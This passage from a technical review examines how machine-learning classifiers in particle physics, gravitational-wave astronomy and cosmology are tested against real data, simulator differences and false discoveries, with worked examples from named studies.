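| Missing energy | 0.490 → 0.480 | 0.480 → 0.488 | 0.405 → 0.401 |

Retraining removed most of the performance loss on shifted events, but in the missing-energy task the retrained network was slightly worse on the original events. The physicists also tested the retrained networks on shifts that the algorithm had designed against the original networks. New shifts designed against the retrained networks might still degrade their performance.

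The smallest network lost the most. The authors think this is because it depends on a few important quantities, while the larger networks base their decisions on many tracks. They also conclude that simple cuts are much less sensitive than networks, but the comparison favours the cuts because the algorithm designed the shifts to fool the networks. Small shifts can also change the result of a cut. For example, a 2 per cent shift can make a 61 GeV jet fail a cut that requires more than 60 GeV. For quark and gluon jets, the cuts' loss of 0.008 ± 0.005 is not clearly smaller than the network's loss of 0.013 ± 0.003.

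The study strengthens the case against relying on histograms alone, because the correlations also agreed and a second classifier detected no difference. But the shifts must be detectable in some way, because the network would perform equally well on the original and shifted events if their signal and background distributions were identical. Some difference must therefore appear in the network's own scores, and physicists can look for it in a control sample. With 10,000 events of one known process, they can measure an efficiency of 0.60 with a random uncertainty of 0.005, so a drop to 0.58 would be four times the uncertainty.

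For a signal without a suitable control sample, physicists can use the size of the drop in signal efficiency to estimate how much an undetected error in the inputs could matter. The authors present this as a robustness check and do not claim that real data contain such an error. In these three tasks, the networks lost 2 to 3 per cent of their signal efficiency, which is small compared with the uncertainties of at least 10 per cent on ATLAS's quark/gluon scale factors. A loss of this size would matter more in an analysis that requires the efficiency to be known to 1 per cent.

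## Gravitational-wave searches: planted signals and real detector noise

Particle physicists measure a classifier's efficiency on real events of a known process. Astronomers who search for gravitational waves know of only a few hundred real signals, too few to measure efficiency this way, but they have months of recorded noise. They add simulated signals to this noise and count how many a search finds. They also time-shift one detector's data to learn how often noise alone produces a candidate.

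Gravitational waves stretch and squeeze space by tiny amounts as they pass. Two black holes orbiting each other emit these waves as they spiral inwards, and the waves rise in frequency and strength until the black holes merge. The LIGO project, which made the first detection in 2015, has two detectors in the United States, at Hanford and Livingston. The signals in this section last from a fraction of a second to about 20 seconds. The detectors' noise changes over time and contains glitches, short disturbances that can look like a merger. Nagarajan and Messenger (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating Machine Learning Biases for the Gravitational Wave Detection Problem*, count 16,531 glitches at Hanford and 28,739 at Livingston in 30 days of data.

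### Matched filtering

The standard search method, matched filtering, compares the data with a calculated waveform called a template. For data s and template h, the signal-to-noise ratio is

ρ = (s|h) / √(h|h), where (a|b) = 4 Re ∫ a(f) b*(f) / S(f) df.

Here a(f) and b(f) are the two series broken down by frequency, the star marks the complex conjugate, and S(f) is the noise power. Dividing by S(f) gives little weight to frequencies where the detector is noisy.

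A simplified case has only three measurements, each scaled so that its noise has a typical size of 1. The product (s|h) is then the sum of s × h over the three. With the template (1, −2, 2), data that match it exactly give ρ = 9 / √9 = 3. Data of (2, 2, 1) have the same energy but give ρ = (2 − 4 + 2) / √9 = 0, because their shape does not match the template.

If astronomers knew the signal's exact shape, and the noise were Gaussian with constant, known power, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio would be (s|h) − (h|h)/2. This rises with ρ, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no other method could do better. In practice, they do not know the masses and spins of the black holes, so they try up to millions of templates and keep the best match, which only approximates the ideal test.

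Glitches break the other assumption, and a loud one can give a high ρ with a template that it hardly resembles. PyCBC, a widely used matched-filter program, therefore also checks how well the template fits. Koloniari, Koursoumpa and colleagues (2024), in *New Gravitational Wave Discoveries Enabled by Machine Learning*, describe the correction. A misfit measure, χ²/ν, is about 1 for a real signal. When it is larger, the program multiplies ρ by

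[½ + ½ (χ²/ν)³]^(−1/6).

A glitch with ρ = 10 and a misfit of 3 drops to 6.4.

A neural network searches without templates. It learns from examples of noise with and without a simulated signal, and returns a score for each short stretch of data.

### How the two tests work

In the planted-signal test, astronomers add simulated mergers to recorded noise at random distances and run the search. If they spread the mergers evenly through a sphere of volume V₀ and the search finds a fraction F of them, its sensitive volume is F × V₀. The sensitive distance is the radius of a sphere with that volume. Suppose a search finds 10 per cent of the mergers planted within 3,000 megaparsecs (Mpc, about 3.3 million light-years each). Its sensitive distance is 3,000 × 0.1^(1/3), or about 1,390 Mpc. Because volume grows as the cube of distance, a modest loss of sensitive distance means a large loss of mergers.

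The fraction of planted signals a search finds is meaningful only at a stated false-alarm rate, because a search that reported every stretch of data would find them all. As *A Search For Gravitational Waves from Perturbed Black Hole Ringdowns* (2009) points out, astronomers cannot turn off the source to record pure noise. But a wave takes at most 10 milliseconds to travel between the two LIGO detectors. If astronomers shift one detector's data in time by much more than that, a real signal no longer appears in both detectors at matching times, and any coincidence between them is accidental. They estimate the false-alarm rate by repeating this with many different shifts and dividing the number of false candidates above a given score by the total length of the shifted data.

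Marx, Benoit and colleagues (2025), in *A machine learning-enabled search for binary black hole mergers*, did this for Aframe, a network that examines 1.5 seconds of data from both detectors at a time. They had 202.4 days of data from LIGO's third observing run, in 2019 and 2020, so they needed about 180 shifts to obtain 100 years of background. One of their candidates was GW200106_134123, whose name gives its date and time. Its false-alarm rate of 1.16 a year means that about 116 events in the shifted data scored higher:

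116 / 100 years = 1.16 per year.

The search covered 0.55 years, so noise would produce 1.16 × 0.55 = 0.64 such events on average. The probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.64), or 47 per cent, so the rate alone is weak evidence for a merger. In contrast, 27 candidates scored higher than anything in the 100 years, which puts the corresponding probability for each below about 0.6 per cent.

Astronomers also estimate how likely a candidate is to be real. If f is the expected density of real signals at the candidate's score and b is the density of noise events, this probability is f / (f + b). For GW200106_134123, the probability was 0.55. The estimate of b comes from real detector noise, but f depends on assumptions about how many mergers occur and what they are like.

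Shifting the data avoids the need to simulate noise, but it removes disturbances that reach both detectors at once, so it underestimates false alarms when the detectors' noise is correlated. More shifts help only up to a point, as *On the background estimation by time slides* (2009) shows. *Leveraging waveform complexity for confident detection of gravitational waves* (2015) reports 1,896 years of background from 30,000 shifts, or about 23 days per shift. The shifts reuse the same noise in new combinations, so the result is reliable only if those days were typical.

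### The 2022 challenge

Early studies of learned searches were hard to compare because they used different data and measures of success. *MLGWSC-1* (Schäfer, Zelenka and colleagues, 2022) described a common test with four data sets of one month each. Six groups took part, four of them with searches based mainly on neural networks. PyCBC provided the matched-filter comparison. The sixth entry, cWB, looks for excess power in both detectors without using a template.

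The third and fourth data sets contained the same kinds of signal, from spinning black holes of 7 to 50 solar masses, planted every 24 to 30 seconds, but the noise was simulated and Gaussian in the third set and real in the fourth. The organisers generated the final data after the deadline. The table gives the sensitive distances at one false alarm a month.

| Search | Simulated noise (Mpc) | Real noise (Mpc) |
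|---|---|---|
| PyCBC (matched filter) | 1,577 | 1,544 |
| cWB (excess power) | 1,252 | 1,229 |
| TPI FSU Jena (network) | 1,488 | 0 |
| Virgo-AUTh (network) | 1,241 | 1,092 |
| CNN-Coinc (network) | 402 | 0 |
| MFCNN (network) | 356 | 650 |

The Jena network did best in simulated noise, reaching 94 per cent of PyCBC's distance, but it found nothing in real noise. Virgo-AUTh did best in real noise, reaching 71 per cent of PyCBC's distance, down from 79 per cent in simulated noise. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so Virgo-AUTh would find about a third as many mergers as PyCBC in real noise (0.71³ is about 0.36) if mergers were spread evenly through space.

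When one false alarm is allowed in a month of data, the one or two highest-scoring noise events set the threshold. A network that scores a couple of glitches above every planted signal therefore has a sensitive distance of zero. The Jena network's problem went beyond a couple of glitches, because its distance was still zero at ten false alarms a month and only 258 Mpc at a hundred.

Both groups had trained on real noise, so Schäfer and colleagues were surprised by the difference. They suggest that Virgo-AUTh's much deeper network was better able to learn what glitches look like. To reject glitches, PyCBC explicitly checks the shape of each candidate and compares its arrival time, strength and phase in the two detectors, whereas the networks had to learn any such comparison from examples.

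The test may even have overstated the networks' performance. The organisers gave participants 81 days of real noise and drew the test month from the same recording, so a network could have trained on some of the glitches in the test.

### Eight new candidates and a second opinion

The Virgo-AUTh group developed its network into AresGW, and Koloniari, Koursoumpa and colleagues applied an improved version to the third observing run. Other searches had reported 43 mergers in the mass range for which AresGW had enough training examples. AresGW gave 34 of them a probability above 0.5 and found eight new candidates.

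The researchers removed known glitches and estimated the false-alarm rates from ten years of time-shifted noise. They then inspected each candidate's spectrogram, which plots the strength of each frequency over time, and kept only those with a visible rising chirp. They checked that the signal reached the two detectors within 15 milliseconds of each other, a limit that allows for timing errors. They also fitted a full waveform model to each candidate and tested the fit with χ². The false-alarm rates do not measure how well these later checks work, including the inspection by eye.

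The eight probabilities add up to 5.94, so by the researchers' estimate about two of the candidates are noise. The false-alarm rates run from 0.27 to 49 a year. GW190607_083827 has a rate of 6.5 a year but a probability of 0.99. These figures are hard to reconcile, because at that rate noise should have produced three or four events that scored at least as high during the 6.7 months of data. The researchers call their rates conservative, partly because some glitches remained in the shifted noise. They also used a different method to calculate the probabilities than the rates, with a background curve fitted to the unshifted data and a score averaged over many starting times.

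Marx and colleagues used Aframe to search the same data and found 41 candidates with a probability above 0.5, all of which other searches had already reported. The official catalogue included 38 of them, compared with 41 to 61 from each of the matched-filter searches that contributed to it. Aframe gave none of AresGW's eight new candidates a probability above 0.5, though it weakly detected four of them. It gave GW190607_083827 a probability of 0.17.

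The two teams' false-alarm rates for this event are closer together than their probabilities. Marx and colleagues think the probabilities differ because Aframe's ignores a candidate's masses. This may not be the whole explanation, because AresGW's formula does not use the individual masses either, though its training covered a narrower range of them. The two networks seem to rate the event as roughly equally unusual, but the teams convert that rating into a probability differently.

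Aframe's results also show that data-quality checks can remove real signals along with glitches. The team discarded its one unreported candidate, which had a probability of 0.6, because a separate glitch classifier found a known type of glitch at the same moment. A data-quality filter also removed GW200129_065458, the strongest signal among the 70 catalogue events in the comparison, to which Aframe had given a probability of 0.99.

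### Have networks overtaken matched filtering?

On the challenge's month of real noise, an earlier version of AresGW reached a sensitive distance of 1,575 Mpc, slightly more than PyCBC's 1,544. Nagarajan and Messenger argue that this measure favours networks that specialise in heavy black holes. Heavier mergers are louder, so the organisers planted them out to greater distances and weighted each merger found in proportion to M^(5/2). M is the chirp mass, a combination of the two masses that largely determines how the signal evolves. A merger with a chirp mass of 40 therefore counts 4^(5/2) = 32 times as much as one with a chirp mass of 10.

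AresGW examines one second of data at a time, so it misses most of each long signal from light black holes. A search that detects few of these signals is also less likely to mistake noise for a signal, so it can use a lower threshold and find more of the heavy mergers that count most.

Nagarajan and Messenger built their own network, Sage, which examines 12 seconds of data at a time, and chose its training examples to reduce this bias. At one false alarm a month, Sage found 11 per cent more planted signals than PyCBC and 48 per cent more than AresGW. By these figures, PyCBC found about a third more signals than AresGW, although AresGW had the larger sensitive distance.

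The AresGW group replied that the test data were contaminated with real signals, because the organisers had removed only the mergers in an early catalogue (Koloniari, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025, *Robustness of Sensitivity Evaluations for Gravitational Wave Detection Algorithms*). A leftover signal can still affect the test after the data are shifted, because a network may give a high score to a strong signal in one detector even when it is paired with noise in the other. One such event, GW190511_125545, had raised AresGW's threshold. When the group removed it and the other known events, the number of planted signals found rose from 2,892 to 3,475, while the sensitive distance rose only from 1,575 to 1,591 Mpc. Sage's lead over AresGW in signals found would shrink from 48 to about 23 per cent if Sage's own count did not also rise.

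However, GW190511_125545 is one of AresGW's own eight candidates, and Aframe did not confirm it as significant. Removing it corrects an error in the test if it is a merger, but if it is a glitch, the test should count it as a false alarm and the lower figure is right.

Koloniari, Lazaridis and colleagues also tested AresGW on ten versions of a month of noise with almost identical planted signals. Before they removed the extra events, the number found ranged from 1,668 to 3,470, and the sensitive distance from 1,459 to 1,575 Mpc. An 11 per cent lead in a single month is therefore weak evidence that one search is better than another. Some of the chance variation affects both searches when they are tested on the same month, but one may mistake a glitch for a signal when the other does not.

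Learned searches are now in routine use. In March 2024, *A machine-learning pipeline for real-time detection of gravitational waves* (2024) reported that no learned search for merging black holes or neutron stars was running in LIGO's fourth observing run. Aframe, a learned search, joined in the second half of the run. According to *AI-enabled gravitational-waves searches for binary neutron stars at optimal sensitivity* (2026), it contributed to 23 public alerts for black-hole mergers, alongside template-based searches. *A Fast and Scalable Transformer Pipeline for Binary Black Hole Detection* (2026) reports that networks have also matched established searches for neutron-star mergers in real data, although the long signals from neutron stars were a major obstacle in 2022.

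Some searches combine the two methods. *Searching for binary black hole mergers with deep learning* (2025) describes one that recovered 31 mergers from the official catalogue, plus a merger that only one independent group had reported. The search also found a new candidate, with a probability of 0.63.

### Unfamiliar signals and unrepeatable events

A planted signal combines real noise with a simulated wave, much as NOvA's hybrid events combined real debris with a simulated electron. It therefore tests how well a search handles real detector noise, but not whether real mergers look like the simulated ones. The training and planted signals also often cover the same range of masses. Aframe missed GW190814, a strong signal with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 25, because one of the two objects was below about 3 solar masses and the training examples started at 5. Aframe's planted signals also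 started at 5, so they could not have revealed this problem.

Networks can recognise some unfamiliar signals. AresGW gave a probability of at least 0.99 to 10 of the 55 known events outside its effective training range, including one with black holes of 65 and 47 solar masses. But astronomers cannot plant a kind of signal that nobody has thought of. A search such as cWB offers some protection against missing one because it does not need a waveform, though its sensitive distance for ordinary mergers is shorter.

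A false-alarm rate also describes a search's behaviour over many events, so it cannot settle whether a particular candidate is real. A particle physicist who doubts a small excess can record more collisions, but each merger happens only once. A second search can reveal a fault in the first, but it uses the same recorded data, and both may mistake the same glitch for a signal. Running more searches can also produce more false alarms. *GWTC-4.0* (2025), which describes the methods behind the current official catalogue, explains that each search reports its own rates and that these rates are not corrected for the number of searches. Four searches that each produce one false alarm a year could together produce up to four a year.

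Astronomers withdraw candidates when they find a problem with the data. *Astrophysical or Terrestrial* (2025) reports 25 retractions alongside the first 200 significant candidates of the fourth observing run. For a weak candidate with no visible fault, astronomers may never learn more than the probability that it is real. If AresGW's estimates are right, about six of its eight new candidates are real mergers. That estimate is useful for studying how often black holes merge, even if nobody can tell which six are real.

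## Cosmology networks that fail when the simulator changes

A planted merger tests a search against real noise, but the wave itself is simulated. Cosmologists who study how matter spreads through the universe depend on simulations even more, because they have only one universe to observe. Their networks usually estimate a number, such as the density of matter, rather than sorting events into signal and background, so they are not classifiers in the sense used so far. This section includes them because they show clearly how a network learns the peculiarities of its simulator. Researchers can train a network on one of several competing simulators and test it on another, because they know the right answer in each.

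### Thousands of small universes

*The CAMELS project* (2022) describes a public collection of 4,233 simulated universes, 2,184 of which include gas as well as gravity. Each simulation follows about 17 million dark matter particles in a cube some 120 million light-years across. No computer can follow individual stars and black holes at that scale, so each code uses simplified rules, called subgrid physics, for how stars form and how exploding stars and black holes heat and expel gas. Codes such as IllustrisTNG, SIMBA, Astrid and Magneticum use different rules and also solve the equations for gas differently. By October 2026 the collection contained nine sets of simulations with gas, according to *FastPM* (2026).

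When researchers ran IllustrisTNG and SIMBA from the same starting conditions, SIMBA produced much hotter gas over large distances because jets from its black holes reach far beyond their galaxies.

For most codes, the researchers ran 1,000 simulations, varying two cosmological parameters and four settings that control how strongly stars and black holes affect gas. The cosmological parameters are Ω_m, the share of the universe's energy that is matter, which runs from 0.1 to 0.5, and σ₈, which measures how strongly matter clumps. A network that performs well across all these settings should, in principle, have learned to cope with uncertain astrophysics.

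### Gas maps and mass maps

Villaescusa-Navarro, Anglés-Alcázar and colleagues (2021), in *Multifield Cosmology with Artificial Intelligence*, trained a convolutional network on 13,500 maps of gas temperature from IllustrisTNG. For each map and each parameter, the network returns an estimate μ and an error bar σ. If θ is the true value, training minimises

log Σ (θ − μ)² + log Σ [(θ − μ)² − σ²]²,

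where the sums run over a batch of maps. The first term is smallest when μ is the average θ of all training simulations that could have produced the map. The second is smallest when σ² is the average squared error. Both averages are over IllustrisTNG universes only, so the error bar allows for chance and for the four settings, but not for the possibility that IllustrisTNG's rules are wrong.

On new maps from IllustrisTNG, the typical error was 3.5 per cent for Ω_m and 5.3 per cent for σ₈. On maps from SIMBA, both the estimates and their error bars were wrong. The researchers did not determine why. They suggested that the gas in the two codes might differ so much that no choice of the four settings makes one resemble the other, or that the network might have learned numerical artefacts.

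Networks trained on maps of total mass, most of which is dark matter, did much better when the simulator changed. In *Robust marginalization of baryonic effects for cosmological inference at the field level* (Villaescusa-Navarro, Genel and colleagues, 2021), a network trained on IllustrisTNG had an error in Ω_m of 3.4 per cent on IllustrisTNG and 3.9 per cent on SIMBA. A network trained on SIMBA had errors of 4.5 per cent on SIMBA and 4.3 per cent on IllustrisTNG.

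Gas physics affects these maps enough that the test is not easy. A network trained on simulations with gravity alone failed on the maps from simulations with gas. The researchers also retrained the original network on blurred maps, and its error bars grew, so it had been using the smallest details, where gas matters most. When they shuffled the pixels of a map, the original network could no longer estimate anything, which shows that it relied on the arrangement of matter and not just the amount.

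Astronomers cannot observe total mass directly, so they infer it from how gravity bends light. That bending reflects the combined mass of everything along the line of sight.

### Matter density from a single galaxy

Villaescusa-Navarro, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Cosmology with one galaxy?*, gave a network up to 17 properties of one simulated galaxy, including the mass of its stars and the highest speed at which matter orbits in it. The network estimated Ω_m from these properties to about 10 per cent for almost any galaxy. But a network trained on IllustrisTNG gave wrong answers on SIMBA, and vice versa.

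Echeverri, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2023), in a follow-up also called *Cosmology with one galaxy?*, measured how badly such networks fail. For each galaxy they calculated χ² = (θ − μ)²/σ², the squared error divided by the square of the error bar. If the error bars were right and the errors followed a bell curve, χ² would exceed 10 for about one galaxy in 600. For a network trained on IllustrisTNG, it exceeded 10 for 5 per cent of galaxies from Astrid, 27 per cent from SIMBA and 38 per cent from Magneticum.

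To find out which properties mattered, the 2022 team removed them one at a time and retrained a faster model based on decision trees. Orbital speed and stellar mass mattered most for both codes, and the share of heavy elements in the stars also ranked high. The team had first tried SHAP, a common method that assigns each input a share of the output, but its ranking was misleading. A network given the five best IllustrisTNG properties according to SHAP had an error 47 per cent larger than one given all 17, compared with 27 per cent larger for the five best by removal. The researchers think SHAP failed because many of the properties are strongly correlated.

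They also proposed a physical explanation. In a universe with more matter, a galaxy with a given mass of stars holds more dark matter, so things orbit faster in it. But the mass of stars that forms in a given amount of dark matter depends on the code. Suppose that, for some stellar mass, the speed in one code is 100 + 200 Ω_m kilometres per second. In a second code, speed rises with Ω_m at the same rate, but fewer stars form, which makes the speed 20 higher at the same stellar mass. A galaxy from the second code with Ω_m = 0.3 then has a speed of 180, and a network trained on the first code will return 0.4 because it has learned the first code's relation between speed and Ω_m.

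When the researchers plotted 10,000 galaxies from each code, orbital speed rose with Ω_m in both, but the galaxies occupied different regions of the plot. A network that used only orbital speed, stellar mass and heavy elements also failed to transfer.

The result could also be a numerical artefact. Every simulation has the same number of dark-matter particles, so each particle must be heavier when Ω_m is higher, by a factor of about nine between 0.1 and 0.5. A network that could work out the particle mass could infer Ω_m from it without using any astrophysics. The researchers think this is unlikely because no input obviously reveals the particle mass, but they could not exclude numerical artefacts. *Cosmology with one galaxy* (2026), which gives a formula for the relation, still describes its physical origin as not fully understood.

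### Positions and velocities

de Santi, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust field-level likelihood-free inference with galaxies*, found clearer evidence about the inputs. They used a graph network, which links each galaxy to its neighbours, on catalogues of about 1,000 galaxies. They trained it on Astrid and tested it on four other codes. With only the galaxies' positions and their velocities along one direction, it performed about as well on the other codes as on Astrid. When the researchers added stellar mass, the error fell on Astrid but rose on most of the others.

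Positions alone were not enough. *Learning cosmology and clustering with cosmic graphs* (2022) had reported errors of 12 to 13 per cent from positions within a single code, but de Santi and colleagues found errors of 24 to 483 per cent in their tests. They suggest that combining positions with velocities works because matter must flow from one place to another in a way that does not depend on how galaxies form.

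*Inductive Biases in Field-Level Cosmological Inference from Galaxy Catalogs* (Baldwin, Genel and Villaescusa-Navarro, 2026) repeated the test with four codes. The table gives the average relative error in Ω_m for networks trained on Astrid.

| Study and inputs | Error on Astrid | Error on other codes |
|---|---|---|
| de Santi and colleagues: positions and velocities | 11.8% | 4.0–13.1% |
| de Santi and colleagues: the same, with stellar mass | 9.6% | 10.7–20.7% |
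| Baldwin and colleagues: positions and velocities | about 10% | 10–17% |
| Baldwin and colleagues: velocities only | about 18% | about 25% |
| Baldwin and colleagues: always guessing the training average | 45% | 42–48% |

The first row slightly overstates the network's performance, because de Santi and colleagues left out five very bad predictions (one for Astrid and four for Magneticum), which they did not do for their other networks. The two teams also disagree about velocities alone, which de Santi and colleagues found too weak to be useful.

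### Other attempted remedies

The training code also mattered. De Santi and colleagues trained networks on Astrid, IllustrisTNG and SIMBA, and the one trained on Astrid transferred best. Astrid's galaxies vary the most, and its catalogues contain from 30 to 5,000 of them. The researchers added variety by changing the minimum stellar mass a galaxy needed to enter the catalogue. However, a network trained on IllustrisTNG simulations with 28 varied parameters, instead of the usual six, did not transfer well, so varying more settings within one code may still not cover what another code does.

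Echeverri and colleagues found that single-galaxy networks trained on two simulation codes worked on both but failed on a third, so training on several codes may not solve the problem. They suggest that such a network may first recognise which code a galaxy came from and then apply the relation it learned for that code, which would not work for a galaxy from any other source.

Jo, Genel and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *Towards Robustness Across Cosmological Simulation Models TNG, SIMBA, ASTRID, and EAGLE*. Their network compresses maps of hydrogen gas into a few numbers, and they trained it to make it as hard as possible to tell from these numbers which simulation code produced a map. On codes left out of the training, it performed about 17 per cent better for Ω_m and 38 per cent better for σ₈ than an ordinary network. Unlike MINERvA's adversarial training, this method needs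 no unlabelled examples from the target. But it can only remove features that differ among the training codes, so a mistake they all share will remain.

Echeverri and colleagues also tried removing the galaxies with the worst errors, those with a χ² of at least 7. For the network trained on Astrid, these made up 11 per cent of IllustrisTNG's galaxies, 26 per cent of SIMBA's and 30 per cent of Magneticum's. With these galaxies removed, the averages for IllustrisTNG and SIMBA were close to the truth, but those for Magneticum were still wrong when Ω_m was above about 0.3. Some improvement was inevitable, because the researchers used the true answer to choose which galaxies to remove, and the true answer isn't known for real galaxies.

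The galaxies with the worst estimates did tend to have properties that were rare or absent in the training data, which astronomers could check without knowing Ω_m. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Cosmology with Scale-Dependent Normalizing Flows* (2025) develops a more general check, but it needs further work before astronomers can use it on real surveys. Such checks may also reject usable data. *Field-Level Comparison and Robustness Analysis of Cosmological N-body Simulations* (2025) points out that a map can look unlike the training data and still yield a correct estimate, because the network uses only part of the map's information.

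### From every available code to the sky

Even if a network works on every simulation code that cosmologists have, the experiments give several reasons to doubt that it will work on real galaxies.

Few codes are available for testing. De Santi and colleagues note that with only Astrid and Magneticum, they would have wrongly concluded that adding stellar mass improved the network in every way. Even if the codes were a random sample of the ways a universe might work, a network that fails on 30 per cent of those ways would pass four tests in a row about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ = 0.24).

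The researchers also used the test codes to choose the network. They tried different inputs and training codes and focused on the combination that transferred best, so its success on those codes is weaker evidence than success on a new code would be. In *The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite*, Nagamine, Oku and colleagues (2026) added a new code to the collection and applied a network trained on IllustrisTNG to it without retraining. They concluded that researchers need to train and test across physically distinct models.

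The codes are also not independent of one another. The simulations in these transfer tests use the same size of cube and the same number of dark-matter particles, so a network that exploited the particle mass could pass on every code and still fail on real observations. The cubes are also too small to include the largest structures in the universe. As with rival generators in collider physics, the truth may lie outside the range of the available simulations. Jo and colleagues say it is uncertain whether the CAMELS simulations cover the real universe.

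Codes that simulate only gravity don't need a theory of star formation, but they still differ in their numerical methods. In the 2025 comparison of such codes, a network worked well on Gadget, Abacus and two others but always overestimated Ω_m on Ramses. This is strong evidence that differences in numerical methods alone can bias a network's estimates.

Real observations add problems that none of the transfer tests include. Baldwin and colleagues used exact velocities, whereas astronomers must infer a galaxy's velocity from its spectrum and a separate, uncertain estimate of its distance. Surveys also miss faint galaxies and cover irregular regions. For single galaxies, *Cosmology with Galaxy Photometry Alone* (2023) uses measured brightness in place of properties that nobody can observe directly. Jo and colleagues mention a 2024 study that applied a network trained on several codes to real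 observations, but that study relied on simulations already adjusted to match the Sloan Digital Sky Survey.

Comparing a network's result on real galaxies with the Ω_m from other measurements, about 0.31, is a weak test because it checks only one value, near the middle of the training range. A network that had learned nothing and always returned the average of Baldwin and colleagues' training set, 0.297, would be within 5 per cent of it. Correct error bars would reveal such a network, but error bars also become unreliable when the simulation code changes. For one of Baldwin and colleagues' velocity networks, the true value lay within one error bar 66 per cent of the time on Astrid, close to the ideal of 68, but only 49 per cent on a set of IllustrisTNG simulations.

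A more demanding test would use several kinds of observation. In their work on gas maps, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues suggest estimating the parameters from some of these observations, running new simulations with those values, and checking whether the simulations predict the rest. Unlike a transfer test, this could reveal an error that all the codes share, provided the error affects the two groups of observations differently.

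## Searches without a specified signal: rediscovering known particles as a test

A classifier trained only on real events cannot learn a simulator's errors. Particle physicists have developed such classifiers, which need neither labels nor a simulated signal. They test these classifiers by adding artificial particles to the data, as gravitational-wave astronomers add artificial mergers, and by checking whether the classifiers can find known particles.

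### Training on two mixtures

Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017), in *Classification without labels*, showed that a classifier can learn to separate signal from background without a labelled example of either. It needs two samples of real events that contain signal in different proportions. Let f₁ and f₂ be the fractions of signal in the two samples, with f₁ > f₂, and let s(x) and b(x) be the densities of signal and background. The densities of the two samples are then

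f₁ s(x) + (1 − f₁) b(x) and f₂ s(x) + (1 − f₂) b(x).

Physicists train an ordinary classifier to tell the two samples apart, so its odds approach the ratio of these densities. Dividing top and bottom by b(x), and writing L for s(x)/b(x), gives

R = (f₁ L + 1 − f₁) / (f₂ L + 1 − f₂).

The slope of R is

dR/dL = (f₁ − f₂) / (f₂ L + 1 − f₂)²,

which is positive whenever f₁ > f₂. R therefore rises with L, and ranking events by R puts them in the same order as ranking them by L, which is the best possible order by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. With f₁ = 0.5 and f₂ = 0.2, for example, an event with L = 4 has R = 1.56 and an event with L = 0.25 has R = 0.74. Physicists do not need to know f₁ or f₂ to train the classifier, but they do need samples with known fractions to measure its efficiency.

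To search for a new particle, physicists guess its mass. They take the events near that mass as the first sample and events from the sidebands as the second. If the particle exists and the guess is right, only the first sample contains a noticeable amount of signal. They then select the events with the highest classifier scores, look for a peak in their mass distribution, and repeat the procedure for other masses.

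If there is no particle, R is 1 everywhere and the classifier can learn only random differences. ATLAS physicists saw this in their first search of this kind, *Dijet resonance search with weak supervision* (2020). The regions their network rated as signal-like lay at random places among the possible jet masses when there was no planted signal, but clustered around the planted particle's properties when there was one.

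A rare signal makes only a small difference between the samples. If f₁ = 0.01 and f₂ = 0, even an event with L = 20 has R = 1.19. Among 100 events, the random scatter is 10 per cent, so an excess of 19 per cent is hard to distinguish from chance. Among 10,000 events, the scatter is 1 per cent and the same excess is obvious. This kind of classifier therefore improves as the amount of signal increases, and learns nothing below a certain amount.

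### When the background differs between the samples

The derivation assumes that background events have the same density in both samples. If the densities are b₁ and b₂, and the second sample contains no signal, the ratio becomes

R = (f₁ L + 1 − f₁) × b₁(x) / b₂(x),

where L is now s(x)/b₁(x). The last factor has nothing to do with the signal but can outweigh it. Suppose background events that resemble the signal are 20 per cent rarer near the guessed mass than in the sidebands. The event with L = 20 then has R = 1.19 × 0.8 = 0.95, and the classifier treats it as less signal-like than an event with R = 1.

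Kasieczka, Nachman and colleagues (2021), in *The LHC Olympics 2020*, report an experiment in which this happened. They deliberately made the jets differ between the samples by adding a tenth of the two jets' combined mass to each jet's mass. At tight selections, the classifier then removed signal more readily than background. The physicists restored almost all of the classifier's performance by penalizing it for telling the same two mass regions apart in simulated background.

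Other methods try to build a better second sample. CATHODE trains a generative model on the sidebands, which is a network that produces artificial events resembling its training examples. It then interpolates to the guessed mass and generates background events there. A more recent ATLAS search, *Weakly supervised anomaly detection for resonant new physics* (2025), uses two other methods, SALAD and CURTAINs. SALAD corrects simulated background with weights learned in the sidebands, and CURTAINs transforms sideband events into events at the guessed mass. All these methods rely on the background changing smoothly with mass. If they model the background incorrectly, the classifier may select background events near the guessed mass and create a false peak, as in the LHCb contest.

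### Three black boxes

The LHC Olympics tested many such methods on simulated data whose contents only the organisers knew. Entrants could first practise on a million background events and 100,000 labelled signal events. In the signal events, a new particle with a mass of 3.5 TeV (3,500 GeV) decayed into two lighter ones, each of which produced a jet with two cores. The organisers then released three "black boxes" and asked what new particle, if any, each contained. They changed the simulator's settings from box to box, so entrants could not assume the background matched the practice data.

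| Box | Contents | Entries before the organisers revealed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 834 signal events among a million; same type of decay as in the practice data, mass 3.823 TeV | Nine entries, four with roughly the right mass |
| 2 | A million background events and no signal | Particles at 4.2, 4.6, 4.8 and 5 TeV; one entry reported no signal |
| 3 | 1,200 events with two jets and 2,000 with three, from one particle of 4.2 TeV | Four entries reported a particle, none of them the right one; one reported no signal |

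Four of the nine entries for the first box were counted as successes, but that somewhat overstates the result. One of the four came from an ordinary network trained on the practice signal, and its author later wrote that it might not have captured any real signal. Only one entry also gave accurate values for the lighter particles' masses and the number of signal events. Another group, searching by hand, mistook a bump for a signal when it was a simulation artefact caused by a setting in Pythia.

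Most entries reported a particle in the second box, which contained none. Kasieczka and colleagues take these false alarms as a sign that the methods may be vulnerable at high masses, where there are few events. One group reported a 4.2 TeV particle in the second box and nothing in the third, which did contain a particle of that mass. Tag N' Train, a mixed-sample method that had found the particle in the first box, found nothing significant in the second or third.

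The organisers had deliberately made the third box difficult. Its particle decayed in two ways, and neither would give a significant excess on its own. Many of the methods were also designed to find jets with unusual internal structure, like those in the practice data, and this signal had less of this structure.

### False discoveries from searching many regions

Physicists measure the strength of an excess in standard deviations, written σ. At a given mass, background alone produces an excess of at least 3σ in about one in 740 searches, and one of at least 5σ, the usual threshold for a discovery, in about one in 3.5 million. In *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning*, another article in the VERaiPHY series, Amram, Letizia and Kuusela (2026) call this probability the local p-value. The global p-value is the probability that background alone produces an excess at least as strong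 anywhere in the search, and it grows with the number of places searched.

Suppose physicists apply six methods to 12 mass windows each, and all 72 results are independent. The local p-value of a 2.9σ excess is 0.0019, but the probability of at least one such excess is

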